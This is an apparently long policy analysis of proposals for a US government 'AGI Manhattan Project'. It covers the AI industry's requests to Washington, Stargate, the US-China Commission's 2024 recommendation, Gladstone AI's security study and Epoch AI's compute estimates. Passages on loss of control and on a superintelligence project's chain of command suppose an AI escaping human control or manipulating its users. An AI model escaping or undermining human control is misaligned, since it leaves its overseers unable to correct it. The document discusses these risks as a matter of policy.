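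| OpenAI's reply to the White House, March 2025 | Waivers from environmental review; priority for turbines and transformers | Guarantees, tax credits, loans and classified contracts | Voluntary testing; exemption from state rules; freedom to train on copyrighted work | Easier sales to trusted countries; strict controls on China |

None of these documents would have let an official decide which models a company trained or when. OpenAI did accept some obligations, such as its economic plan's proposed requirement that AI companies give public universities "meaningful amounts" of compute. But its democratic principles also included preventing governments from using AI to amass power over their citizens.

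The administration granted some of the companies' requests. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders* describes a July 2025 order that sped up federal reviews for large data centres, including projects with at least $500 million in committed spending. The action plan released with it endorsed "private-sector-led innovation", much as the companies had hoped.

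Government contracts could still bring the control the companies wanted to avoid. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports that OpenAI signed its own agreement hours after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. Altman admitted "the optics don't look good". A private contractor can refuse the government's terms, but the Anthropic dispute showed that the government could then blacklist it, and that it could lose much more than one sale.

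Some people in the industry eventually asked for firmer rules. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called that July for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips for China. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to help create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to outpace human control. Mandatory tests would limit what companies could release, but they would still own the models and run the research.

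### Stargate

On the day of Scale AI's advertisement, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes it as a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in data centres and other infrastructure for OpenAI, $100 billion of it immediately. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The other initial investors were Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates.

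The setting led some people to think the government was paying. NewsNation's *No, the government is not giving Chat GPT $500 billion* explains that the money would come from the companies. The plan was also older than the new administration. The press had first reported on it in March 2024, and the first data centres were already under construction in Texas.

Trump's contribution was to make building easier. He promised to "help a lot through emergency declarations" so that the companies could produce the electricity they needed, according to CBS News. This matched what OpenAI had been asking for since November, except that Stargate came with no federal promise to buy its output.

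It was unclear whether the companies had $500 billion. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, said SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". He had an obvious motive to belittle the project, but OpenAI's announcement stated only an intention to invest the money and did not show that investors had committed the full sum.

The New Atlantis calls Stargate a step towards the Manhattan Project for AGI that Aschenbrenner expects, though its yearly budget was only about a tenth of the trillion dollars he thinks will be necessary. The resemblance is mostly in size. Stargate's announcement mentioned AGI and national security, but private investors owned the company and OpenAI ran it. Its partners included an Emirati investment firm, which would have been unusual in a project run the way Groves ran the Manhattan Project.

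### The charge of self-interest

The Center for AI Policy, which advocates for AI safety laws, criticized Altman's essay the day it appeared. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said Altman was "just asking for investments that will benefit his business" while proposing no immediate regulation. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also found an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports a similar complaint about a later set of OpenAI proposals, which critics called a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

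Scale AI's financial interest is even clearer, since it sold data services and Wang wanted the government to spend a larger share of its AI money on data. By his figures, that share was at most 10%, and he wanted it to move towards the industry's 30%. The company was also willing to sell abroad, and announced a deal with the government of Qatar a month after the advertisement, according to Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025).

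OpenAI argued that the public would benefit too. Lehane told the CSIS audience that a five-gigawatt group of data centres would, by the company's own estimates, create about 17,000 construction jobs and another 40,000 jobs supporting the site, and that local universities could have some of the compute. Albergotti defended Wang by arguing that it would be a "huge mistake" to see such proposals only as self-interested hype, because the United States could suffer badly if it dismissed AI's importance. But Green-Lowe also thought AI was important, and objected instead to what Altman wanted the government to do about it.

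A policy can be good even if the company requesting it would profit, so the requests need to be judged separately. Faster permits and new power lines would help OpenAI's competitors and anyone else who needs electricity. The copyright request is more one-sided, because writers and publishers would bear the cost. OpenAI defended it by warning that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not.

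The purchase promises are the hardest to justify from OpenAI's own papers. The company said that global investors had $175 billion waiting for AI infrastructure and that the money would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States did not attract it, but its infrastructure plan offered no evidence that these investors were considering China. In January 2025, OpenAI wrote that private markets alone might not be able to pay for everything, and eight days later it announced $500 billion of private investment. Both could be true, since a nuclear plant is a slower and riskier investment than a data centre. But a purchase promise is meant to move risk from investors to taxpayers, who would have to pay even if demand for AI fell short of OpenAI's forecasts.

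## The US-China Commission's recommendation of November 2024

On 19 November 2024, six days after Lehane's talk about the "compute gap", the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress its annual report. The first of its key recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to obtain AGI. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who had written as a private citizen, and OpenAI, which had a business to promote, the Commission was a public body created by Congress, with members from both parties.

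### A commission without powers

Congress set up the Commission in October 2000, around the time it was deciding whether to give China permanent normal trade relations. In *The China Commission's Report*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview with two commissioners, Michael Kuiken explains that Congress approved the closer trade ties but wanted someone to monitor both China and the executive branch. The Commission studies how trade with China affects US national security and reports every year. It cannot fund a programme, give orders to an agency or introduce a bill.

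The Democratic and Republican leaders in the House and Senate each appoint three commissioners to two-year terms. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, chose Kuiken. House Speaker Mike Johnson chose Leland Miller, who runs China Beige Book, a company that sells data on the Chinese economy. According to the Commission's *Commission Members*, the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, reappointed Randall Schriver, a former assistant secretary of defense. This balance makes it hard for either party to dismiss the Commission as a tool of the other, but it doesn't ensure that any of the 12 commissioners knows much about AI.

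For the 2024 report, the commissioners held six public hearings, including one on emerging technologies, and heard from 59 expert witnesses. They also travelled to Taiwan and Japan and received classified briefings from US intelligence agencies. A staff of analysts did most of the research for the report, which ran to nearly 800 pages and contained 32 recommendations.

Congress sometimes takes the Commission's advice. The commissioners say that a 2018 law included many of their 2017 recommendations on foreign investment. Kuiken credits the Commission with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies.

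Kuiken told ChinaTalk that people in Congress spend their days on the "alligators closest to the boat", while the Commission looks for problems on the horizon. By that measure, the AGI recommendation could do some good just by getting members of Congress to think about AGI, though the commissioners asked for much more than that.

### The goal and the definition

The Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund" a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A government can acquire a capability by building it, as Groves did, or by buying it from a company. The comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests building, while the contracts the Commission went on to propose suggest buying. The Commission did not name an agency to run the programme or give a cost or deadline.

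The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or beats human abilities "across all cognitive domains" and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different standards. An AI that does accounting as well as a competent accountant and chemistry as well as a competent chemist might meet the first. To meet the second, it would have to beat the best accountant, the best chemist and the best person in every other field, which most people would call superintelligence.

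The Commission was also wrong to say that AGI is "generally" defined this way. Hammond's weak AGI, for example, only has to compete with a typical college-educated person.

In an early account of the report, MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quoted the Commission as writing that AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The Commission's current text has "surpass", so "usurp" was presumably a slip.

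The vagueness would matter in practice because somebody has to decide when the programme has succeeded. Groves could judge success by whether the bomb exploded, but this definition gives officials no such clear test. Suppose that in 2028 a company delivers a model that is better than most professionals at their own jobs but worse than the best few mathematicians and trial lawyers. Officials could declare the programme a success and end the contracts under the first half of the definition, but would have to keep paying under the second.

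### Contracts for the leading companies

One of the Commission's two specific proposals was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the funding for it, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others".

Congress usually provides money a year at a time, and an agency can't normally promise to spend money it has not yet received. Multiyear authority lets an agency commit to several years of purchases, as the Pentagon does for some ships and aircraft. This would help a company planning a data centre, because lenders are more willing to finance construction when a reliable customer has already signed up. OpenAI's "government backstops" for energy were based on the same idea.

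The word "leading" favours companies that are already ahead. A new company with a better method would have to qualify as one of the "others". The Commission set no conditions on who would own the resulting models, how the companies would protect them from spies or whether the government would have first use of them. An agency could write such conditions into the contracts, but Congress would have provided the money before they were decided.

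The commissioners also did not say how much money they had in mind. They wanted the companies to advance "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", so the right amount depends on what other countries are doing. If China doubled its spending, the United States might have to respond. But the Commission thought the United States was already ahead in AI models, so a sceptical member of Congress could have used the same standard to argue that private investment was enough.

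### The DX rating

The other specific action was for Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules under the Defense Production Act.

The system's lower rating is DO. A supplier must fill DO orders ahead of ordinary commercial ones if necessary to deliver them on time, and it must fill DX orders ahead of both. Suppliers generally have to accept rated orders. They also pass the rating on when they buy parts, so a factory making a DX-rated transformer can claim copper and steel ahead of other buyers. The Pentagon normally keeps DX for a few top-priority programmes, such as nuclear missiles.

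Suppose a factory can finish one large transformer in April, another in August and a third in December. In January a utility orders one to replace an ageing unit that supplies a town. In February a naval shipyard orders one with a DO rating, and in March an AI company orders one for a data centre. All three customers want delivery in April.

| Buyer | Delivery if the data centre's order has no rating | Delivery if the data centre's order has a DX rating |
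|---|---|---|
| Utility, no rating | August | December |
| Naval shipyard, DO rating | April | August |
| Data centre | December | April |

With the DX rating, the data centre gets its transformer eight months sooner, but the shipyard and the utility each wait four months longer because the factory still makes only three transformers. If the old unit fails in October, people in the town will have a power cut so that the AI company can start earlier. That might be justified if a few months could decide who gets AGI first, but it would be hard to justify if the data centre was going to run an ordinary chatbot.

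Much therefore depends on what counts as part of the "ecosystem". Chips obviously do, but a data centre also needs turbines, cooling equipment, cables and backup generators. If the Pentagon gave a DX rating to everything that every data centre ordered, the AI companies would displace other buyers but still have to wait behind one another, and the missile programmes would no longer be served first.

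The Manhattan District used its top AAA rating more sparingly, only for individual orders that it could justify. The Commission may have intended something similar, since it wrote that the rating should ensure that "this project receives national priority". If so, only orders for the government's AGI programme would qualify. But the text assigns the rating to items instead of the programme, so a secretary of defense could read it either way.

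### Kuiken's idea

Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that he was the one who "put this idea on the table". He recalled telling the other commissioners that they should assume China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was and how fast it was moving, and that they shouldn't count on US intelligence agencies to warn them. He told them they should act decisively to get a "strategic North Star project" going.

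He was answering a question about R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had startled Washington a few weeks earlier, so hindsight may have made the warning sound neater than it was. He did not say who drafted the recommendation or whether anyone objected.

All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, but it ran to hundreds of pages on subjects from Hong Kong to unsafe toys, so the vote doesn't show how many of them would have made AGI a priority on their own. They did agree on the ten most important recommendations, which included the AGI programme. MeriTalk called the programme the top recommendation because it was listed first, but the Commission said only that all ten were "of particular significance".

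Kuiken argues from precaution. If AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage and China could build it in secret, a government that waits for proof may act too late. He had also worked for years with some of the most sensitive material the US government collects, so he had good reason to know the limits of intelligence gathering.

But the argument supports the same programme whatever China is doing. Signs of a Chinese AGI project would be a reason to race, and a lack of signs would only mean that the intelligence agencies had missed it. Roosevelt's advisers reasoned similarly about Germany. They were right that they couldn't be sure, but the German army had already decided against a major effort to build a bomb.

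In another of its ten key recommendations, the Commission asked for a classified assessment, within 180 days, of whether US intelligence could detect Chinese preparations for war, such as stockpiling oil or switching factories from civilian to military production. A similar assessment of Chinese work on AGI would have been cheaper than a Manhattan Project, and the Commission could have asked for it first, but none of the ten recommendations does so.

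### What the Commission knew about Chinese AI

In part of a chapter on competition in AI, the Commission found that the United States and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips, and that the United States also led in total compute and AI models. The United States and China each had some advantages in data. China was making "rapid advancements" in AI but having "mixed success" across the field as a whole. The commissioners also worried about a loophole through which Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips might rent time on them in data centres outside China.

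According to these findings, China was a strong competitor but was behind in most of what matters for training frontier models. The findings cover the AI industry in general, and the Commission presented no separate evidence that China was trying to build AGI.

A better argument for the programme comes from the chapter's introduction, where the commissioners wrote that some technologies give an advantage to the first country to master them, and that the leader in these will "tip the balance of power in its favor". If AGI is such a technology, a country might want to develop it first even if no other country is close behind. But this argument depends on what AGI will do for the country that has it, which Aschenbrenner had at least tried to explain and the Commission did not discuss.

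Miller told ChinaTalk that the Commission's staff often tell commissioners that the evidence doesn't support something they want to write. Perhaps somebody did so about the recommendation for an AGI Manhattan Project. The report contains a good deal of research on Chinese chips and batteries, but almost none on AGI.

### The outside ties of Kuiken and Helberg

Kuiken worked in the Senate for nearly 23 years. He spent more than a decade on the staff of the Armed Services Committee and later became Schumer's national security adviser. He was also a staff member for over seven years for the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence briefings. The USCC's official biography, *Mike Kuiken*, credits him with designing the strategy that got the CHIPS and Science Act through Congress. That law subsidized American chip factories, so he had recent experience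 of spending public money to keep ahead of China. He also helped set up Schumer's AI forums for senators.

The biography also lists several private roles. Kuiken runs Silver Valley Strategies, which advises company founders, chief executives and investors on dealing with governments. He is an adviser to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete with China in technology. He sits on a council that advises Anthropic on national security and the public sector.

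The biography dates from 2026 and gives no start dates for these roles, so he may not have had the tie to Anthropic when he proposed the AGI programme. By 2026, though, he was advising the company, which would have been an obvious candidate for the contracts he had recommended.

Jacob Helberg, another of the 12, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and intelligence agencies. Palantir doesn't train frontier models, but it could have qualified for contracts as one of the "others". The Washington Post had also expected it, among other companies, to gain from the Trump allies' draft order. Helberg became the recommendation's most quoted defender after telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". There is no sign that he wrote it, and he has no special role in Kuiken's account. He had left the commission by the following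 autumn, when the USCC's *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025) no longer listed him.

None of this shows that either man acted for money. Congress wants commissioners who understand the technology business, and such people often work in it. Kuiken's record in the Senate is enough to explain his interest in a large public programme. But the Commission was asking for open-ended spending on a few companies, and a member of Congress would have wanted to know which commissioners advised any of them. The recommendation did not include that information.

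### The missile gap

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who was writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, published a detailed critique on the day the report came out. He had searched its 793 pages for evidence for Helberg's claim and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States build it. Reuters had printed the claim unchallenged in a story of about 300 words, which far more people would read than the report.

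Lovely also found mistakes about AI. The Commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed (ChatGPT came out with a model called GPT-3.5). The Commission also described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model" and wrote that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. Lovely considered the definition of AGI the most telling error because it appeared in the second sentence of the recommendation and nobody could say what would satisfy it.

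One reader who shared Lovely's doubts about a Chinese race to AGI thought the list of errors was beside the point. The reader argued that someone can be hazy about the names of OpenAI's products and still be right that AGI would be enormously important, and that picking at such mistakes makes a sensible discussion harder. Lovely answered that he didn't expect commissioners to be AI experts, but he expected a commission that wanted to start an arms race to show a draft to someone who knew that ChatGPT-3 didn't exist.

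The reader was right about the product names, which have no bearing on whether AGI is possible or dangerous. But the definition matters, because it would determine what the government was paying for. The errors also make it less likely that the Commission took much expert advice on AGI before making its recommendation.

Lovely compared the report to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, defence officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and was used to justify a large military build-up. Then new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. Lovely feared that a story about Chinese AGI would drive policy in the same way, and noted that Lehane had just been talking about a "compute gap".

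The comparison is not exact. The politicians of the 1950s said the United States had fallen behind, while the Commission said it was ahead in AI models and compute. Helberg's claim was about what China intended, which is harder to confirm with photographs than the existence of missiles. A Chinese AGI project might also look like a large commercial data centre from the outside.

But the comparison exposes a weakness in Kuiken's argument. Better intelligence ended the belief in a missile gap. Kuiken told his colleagues not to wait for intelligence, and anyone who followed that advice in 1958 would have gone ahead with the build-up.

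In his exchange with the reader, Lovely went further, arguing that the Commission's failure to produce evidence was itself good evidence that China was not racing, since the Commission had every reason to look. This goes a bit too far, because the Commission puts some of what it learns from intelligence agencies into a classified annex and might have had evidence it couldn't print. Kuiken's own account makes that less likely, however, since he would hardly have needed to ask his colleagues to assume the worst if he had secret proof of a Chinese AGI project.

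### Loss of control

Critics also objected that the Commission had ignored AI safety. Its recommendations don't mention AI safety, alignment (the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend) or the testing of AI models. They do cover product safety. One asks government auditors to investigate the safety certificates of consumer products and medical devices from China, and another would let a regulator order recalls of dangerous Chinese goods.

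Axios asked Kuiken about the fear that people could lose control of AGI. "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week," he replied. He accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said people would have to confront them.

Kuiken said who he would like to have in charge of AGI, and most of his audience in Washington would agree with him. But the worry about loss of control is that nobody would be in charge, and it would then matter much less whose laboratory the AI had come from. His answer addresses that worry only if an American programme would be better at keeping control than a Chinese one. That may be true, but a programme "dedicated to racing" has less time for tests, and the Commission suggested nothing to make up for that.

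Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, gave a somewhat better answer. He thought the Trump administration wanted to let companies get on with their work but was not "completely allergic" to regulation if it became necessary. He was more worried that Americans would be "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". His view leaves room for safety rules later, but it assumes that officials would notice the danger in time, even though he and Kuiken did not trust them to notice a Chinese breakthrough.

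The Commission could have dealt with much of this in a sentence or two, for example by making safety tests a condition of the contracts. An agency could still add that condition under the recommendation as written, but Congress would have clearly told it to hurry without telling it to require tests.

### Quantum computing in 2025

The Commission's next report, published in November 2025, made 28 recommendations. None of those listed in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) calls for an AGI programme. The most ambitious technological goal was now "Quantum First" by 2030, a national effort to build quantum computers that could outperform ordinary ones in code-breaking, drug discovery and materials science. Breaking Defense covered this goal under the headline *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

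The quantum plan was much better thought out than the AGI programme had been. It had a deadline and three specific uses, and the commissioners said the money would fund laboratories, fellowships and a new institute for quantum software, among other things. They were also more open about what they didn't know. They wrote that "for the purposes of this recommendation" the Commission "presumes" that China is racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and is probably hiding its most advanced work. This is Kuiken's argument about AGI applied to another technology, but this time the commissioners made clear that it was an assumption.

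The list still included AI. The Commission wanted the government to end sales to China of chips above a certain level of performance and allow China only to rent access to them through the cloud, where American companies could watch for military use. It also proposed a task force on robots and other autonomous systems. These measures would slow China down or bring AI into American factories and armed forces, but they would not pay anyone to build AGI.

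The Commission kept recommendation 8 secret. Its public list gives only the subject, "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", and refers members of Congress to a classified annex. Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* counts it among the ten priorities for 2025 and reports that it covers AI. The public list does not confirm this. The AGI programme could have moved into the annex, or the secret recommendation could be about something else, such as spying on Chinese chip factories.

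The commissioners never said publicly why they had dropped the idea. They do sometimes repeat advice that Congress hasn't taken, as with their proposals on foreign investment in 2017, 2023 and 2025. Kuiken hadn't lost influence either, since he became vice chair for the 2026 report, with Schriver as chair.

### Data and chips in 2026

In March 2026 the Commission published *Two Loops*, a paper by one of its analysts that fits badly with the idea of a race to AGI. Luong (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI, then explains that Chinese officials use a similar term, usually translated as "general AI", to mean AI with broad abilities that companies can adapt to particular industries. These officials care about results such as higher productivity in factories. Luong describes this as a different theory of how a country wins at AI. American companies are betting on the most powerful model,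 while China is betting on using good-enough models widely and learning from the data they produce.

Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has settled for it because export controls keep the best chips out of reach. The paper is a staff analyst's work, and the commissioners didn't vote on it. But if it is right, the 2024 programme might have won a race to AGI that China wasn't running, and done little to help the United States compete in the robots and industrial data that Luong thinks will matter. An AGI laboratory in California would not by itself supply American factories with either. A firm believer in AGI would reply that an AI better than any engineer could design the robots too.

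By August, Kuiken himself was putting data first. That month the Commission published a study of how China treats data as a national asset, which argued that American companies had nearly used up the open internet as training data, while China was collecting records from factories and other businesses that no one could copy from a website. Kuiken said in an interview about the study that the Commission's most important recommendation was for Congress to create a national data strategy, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on a Reuters report.

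Kuiken had just led the Commission's first trip to China in seven years, and he complained that many of the meetings it had asked for never took place. The same article quotes Denis Simon, a specialist in Chinese technology, who said that Beijing sees the Commission as a participant in US policy rather than a neutral investigator, so letting the heads of Chinese technology companies speak to it frankly would be risky. This limits what the commissioners can find out about Chinese plans for AGI.

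The 2026 report followed on 18 November, with 30 recommendations. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists two technology chapters, one on data and one on China's efforts to control every layer of AI from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes the main proposals on AI and does not mention an AGI programme, though it does not cover all 30 recommendations. The commissioners wanted independent security checks on Chinese AI models before Americans could use them in sensitive places such as power grids. They also wanted a federal data initiative.

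The Commission's chip proposal two years later had something in common with the DX rating, which was meant to put American AI companies at the front of the queue for scarce equipment. American companies that sell advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs, including high-speed memory and the specialised factories that assemble the finished chips. The Commission wanted to keep Chinese customers behind American companies in the queue, but no longer used a Manhattan Project as the justification.

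## How a national project would be secured and how large it could be

Two studies published in 2025 tried to work out some of the practical details that the Commission had left open in its programme. In April, the consultancy Gladstone AI described how a national project might protect itself from spies and saboteurs. In July, Epoch AI estimated how large a model the government could train on a wartime budget.

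### Gladstone's investigation

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI wrote *America's Superintelligence Project*. The State Department had hired their four-person firm in 2022 to report on the risks of AI, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*.

For the new study, the Harrises spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, AI researchers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They also toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators, who looked for ways to attack it. Most of the sources are anonymous, and the Harrises blacked out many passages. That is sensible in a document about weaknesses, but outsiders can't check some of the most alarming claims as a result.

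The Harrises cite a former defence official with long counterintelligence experience for their claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading US AI company. Company insiders had told them earlier that foreign states were regularly stealing models. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable model, and said managers had left them open for months. These accounts are good evidence that theft was possible but weaker evidence that it had happened at every company.

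If the Harrises are right, the United States has no lead to protect. Chinese agencies can spy on American companies and American agencies legally can't, so a breakthrough in California might help the Chinese military before it helps the Pentagon. The Harrises therefore want the government to secure the research before speeding it up, whereas the Commission had asked mainly for speed. In the Harrises' view, a priority rating that got a data centre built sooner would also bring forward China's next model.

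### Sites, suppliers and staff

The former special forces operators found that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. Preventing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. The Harrises point out that sabotage can also lead to theft, because a project that loses its secure site must stop or move its work somewhere less secure.

They recommend a new data centre in the middle of the country, far from any city, where it would be harder to spy on and an attack would hurt fewer people. Several teams had studied whether owners could upgrade an existing building to the necessary standard, and tentatively concluded that they could not. Some of the protections depend on the building's layout. One expert thought that even the second-highest level on a common scale of AI security would take 18 months to two years to reach.

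The project would also depend on foreign parts. Some data-centre equipment has no supplier outside China, and a hostile manufacturer could tamper with it in ways that inspectors might miss. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, where they also go through the final step of being packaged with their memory. A packaging plant planned for Arizona would open only in 2028, with about a tenth of the capacity that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expected to have by then. The Harrises want to move this production to the United States and also to start building within months. Production can't move that quickly, and they accept that an early project would have to use some foreign parts. They think the chips already in the United States would probably be enough to train superintelligence if it came within about two years.

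A senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half of the researchers at the leading companies were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. The Harrises describe how Chinese intelligence pressures such people through relatives in China. They propose intrusive vetting, in which investigators would ask about family and travel, monitor communications and inspect personal phones. Private firms would do the background checks because government clearances take too long, and an executive order would let companies dismiss people who failed them.

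The Harrises admit that the project would lose some of its most capable staff as a result. The loss could be larger than they allow for. Chinese intelligence may never have contacted a researcher with a grandmother in Shanghai, and researchers the project turned away might go to work for Chinese companies instead.

### Who would be in charge

After talking to officials from dozens of agencies, the Harrises concluded that the Department of Energy was the agency most likely to host a project, because it has expertise in supercomputers, nuclear security and power. But most of the specialists they asked, including people inside the government, doubted that the government could run one well from day to day. AI research moves too fast for federal hiring and budgeting. The Harrises suggest a partnership in which companies build the AI while officials supervise security, safety and the chain of command.

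The Harrises were also unsure whether anyone could control a superintelligence. They asked 12 current or former researchers at leading companies how likely a loss of control was, and typical answers ran from 10% to 80%. Such a wide range mostly shows that nobody knows, but even 10% would be an extraordinary risk for a government to take. The Harrises want safety experts to report directly to the project's leaders, with legal protection for whistleblowers. They also want the United States to keep the option of not building superintelligence.

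The chain of command would borrow from the one for nuclear weapons. Several leaders with different responsibilities would have to approve major decisions, and nobody could be alone when using a highly persuasive AI. Unlike Aschenbrenner, the Harrises think the existing checks and balances could fail against superintelligence, so they want new ones in place before the work begins.

Nuclear weapons are a limited guide, though, because a missile officer has to decide little more than whether to launch and at what, while someone using an AI can ask it for almost anything. The Harrises leave open how many people should sign off on a decision, which decisions count as major, and who would test the loyalty of the people in charge. They also think the project would have to disrupt Chinese AI work from the start, which critics fear would provoke sabotage in return.

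### The cost and the compute

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) examined how large a national AI project could be if the government pooled the private sector's chips and spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Moon programme did at its peak. They did not predict or recommend such a project.

Berg and Ho base their main calculation on spending during the Moon programme. NASA's whole budget peaked at about 0.8% of GDP, with Apollo accounting for about half of that. The same 0.8% would be $244 billion a year today. They assume the project spends that much for three years, 80% of it on hardware. A dollar bought about 22 billion operations per second in 2025, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. Chips in a training run operate at only about 40% of their rated speed, but using less precise numbers doubles the rate. The calculation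 then assumes the project runs all its chips for 100 days.

Berg and Ho worked this out for the Apollo-era share. Changing only the budget gives the figures for the Manhattan Project's share.

| Step | Manhattan Project's share | Apollo-era share |
|---|---|---|
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Spending per year | $122 billion | $244 billion |
| Hardware per year | $98 billion | $195 billion |
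| Rated speed after three years, operations per second | 8.6 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²² |
| Operations in a 100-day training run | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Compared with GPT-4 | 2,800 times | 5,600 times |

Halving the budget would have a limited effect because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, companies would make up a factor of two in six months.

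As a check, Berg and Ho projected that Nvidia's chip sales to American customers would total the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, the standard Nvidia AI chip of 2023, by the end of 2027. They calculated that this many chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. They settled on a headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 500 times as many as xAI used to train Grok 3, the largest training run known when they wrote.

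Epoch AI had previously expected training runs of about this size at the end of the decade, so Berg and Ho concluded that a national project would gain around two years. The gain depends on how fast companies would have increased their training compute without the project. At fourfold growth a year, they would take four and a half years from Grok 3 in February 2025 to reach a 500-fold increase, and a project that finished at the end of 2027 would be about 20 months ahead of them. Epoch AI has since put the growth rate at about fivefold a year. At that rate, companies would reach the same size by the end of 2028, and the project would gain only a year.

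Berg and Ho also found that pooling existing chips would by itself give the largest training run four to five times as much compute, equivalent to about a year of progress. Roughly half of their two-year gain would therefore require no new money, but the government would need the power to take chips from their current users. Epoch AI has found that most AI compute probably isn't at the frontier companies, so many of those losing chips would be businesses that aren't competing to build AGI.

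More compute would not necessarily bring AGI forward proportionally. Berg and Ho note that companies run smaller experiments before they risk a huge one, and these take time however many chips there are. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, took longer to train than planned. A war over Taiwan might both prompt a national project and cut off its chip supply.

### Enough power in one place

Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They didn't expect electricity to be the main obstacle, because the gas plants already planned for 2027 would add 8.8 gigawatts.

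The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that chips working at 40% of their rated speed would draw only 40% of their full power. A chip waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity. Without this assumed reduction, the project would need 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice what the new gas plants could supply.

The higher figure seems closer to what real data centres use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 megawatts in November 2026, when Epoch AI expected it to have computing power equal to about a million H100s. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need about 22 gigawatts. Newer chips will be more efficient, but they would have to be three times as efficient to bring the total down to 7.4 gigawatts.

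In December 2024, Department of Energy officials told the Harrises that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt in one place within a couple of years. The Harrises thought three to five gigawatts was possible with enough gas turbines and fewer environmental rules. Nearly two years later, the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1.04 gigawatts. The officials were about right, although no company had been able to set the environmental rules aside.

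A project could spread its chips over several states to find enough power. It would probably have to, since the largest data centre Epoch AI expects at the start of 2028 would hold the equivalent of only 3.7 million H100s. But intelligence specialists told the Harrises that the cables between distant sites would be too vulnerable. The training run Berg and Ho describe may therefore be too big for the kind of site the Harrises want to guard.

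### Private spending in 2026

By late 2026, AI companies were spending far more than either budget in the table. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the capital spending that five companies planned for the year: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, and up to $145 billion at Meta and $88 billion at SpaceX, which owns xAI. The total, as much as $828 billion, is nearly seven times the wartime-scale budget of $122 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that the first four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September. At that pace, they would spend the wartime-scale budget in less than eight weeks.

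Some of this money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimated that AI would account for about 75% of spending in a similar group of companies. At that share, AI spending would be about $620 billion, still five times the wartime-scale budget.

The companies also build abroad, but Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counted only AI-related investment inside the United States, which came to about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Even by this narrower measure, private companies' investment matched NASA's peak share of GDP and was twice the Manhattan Project's.

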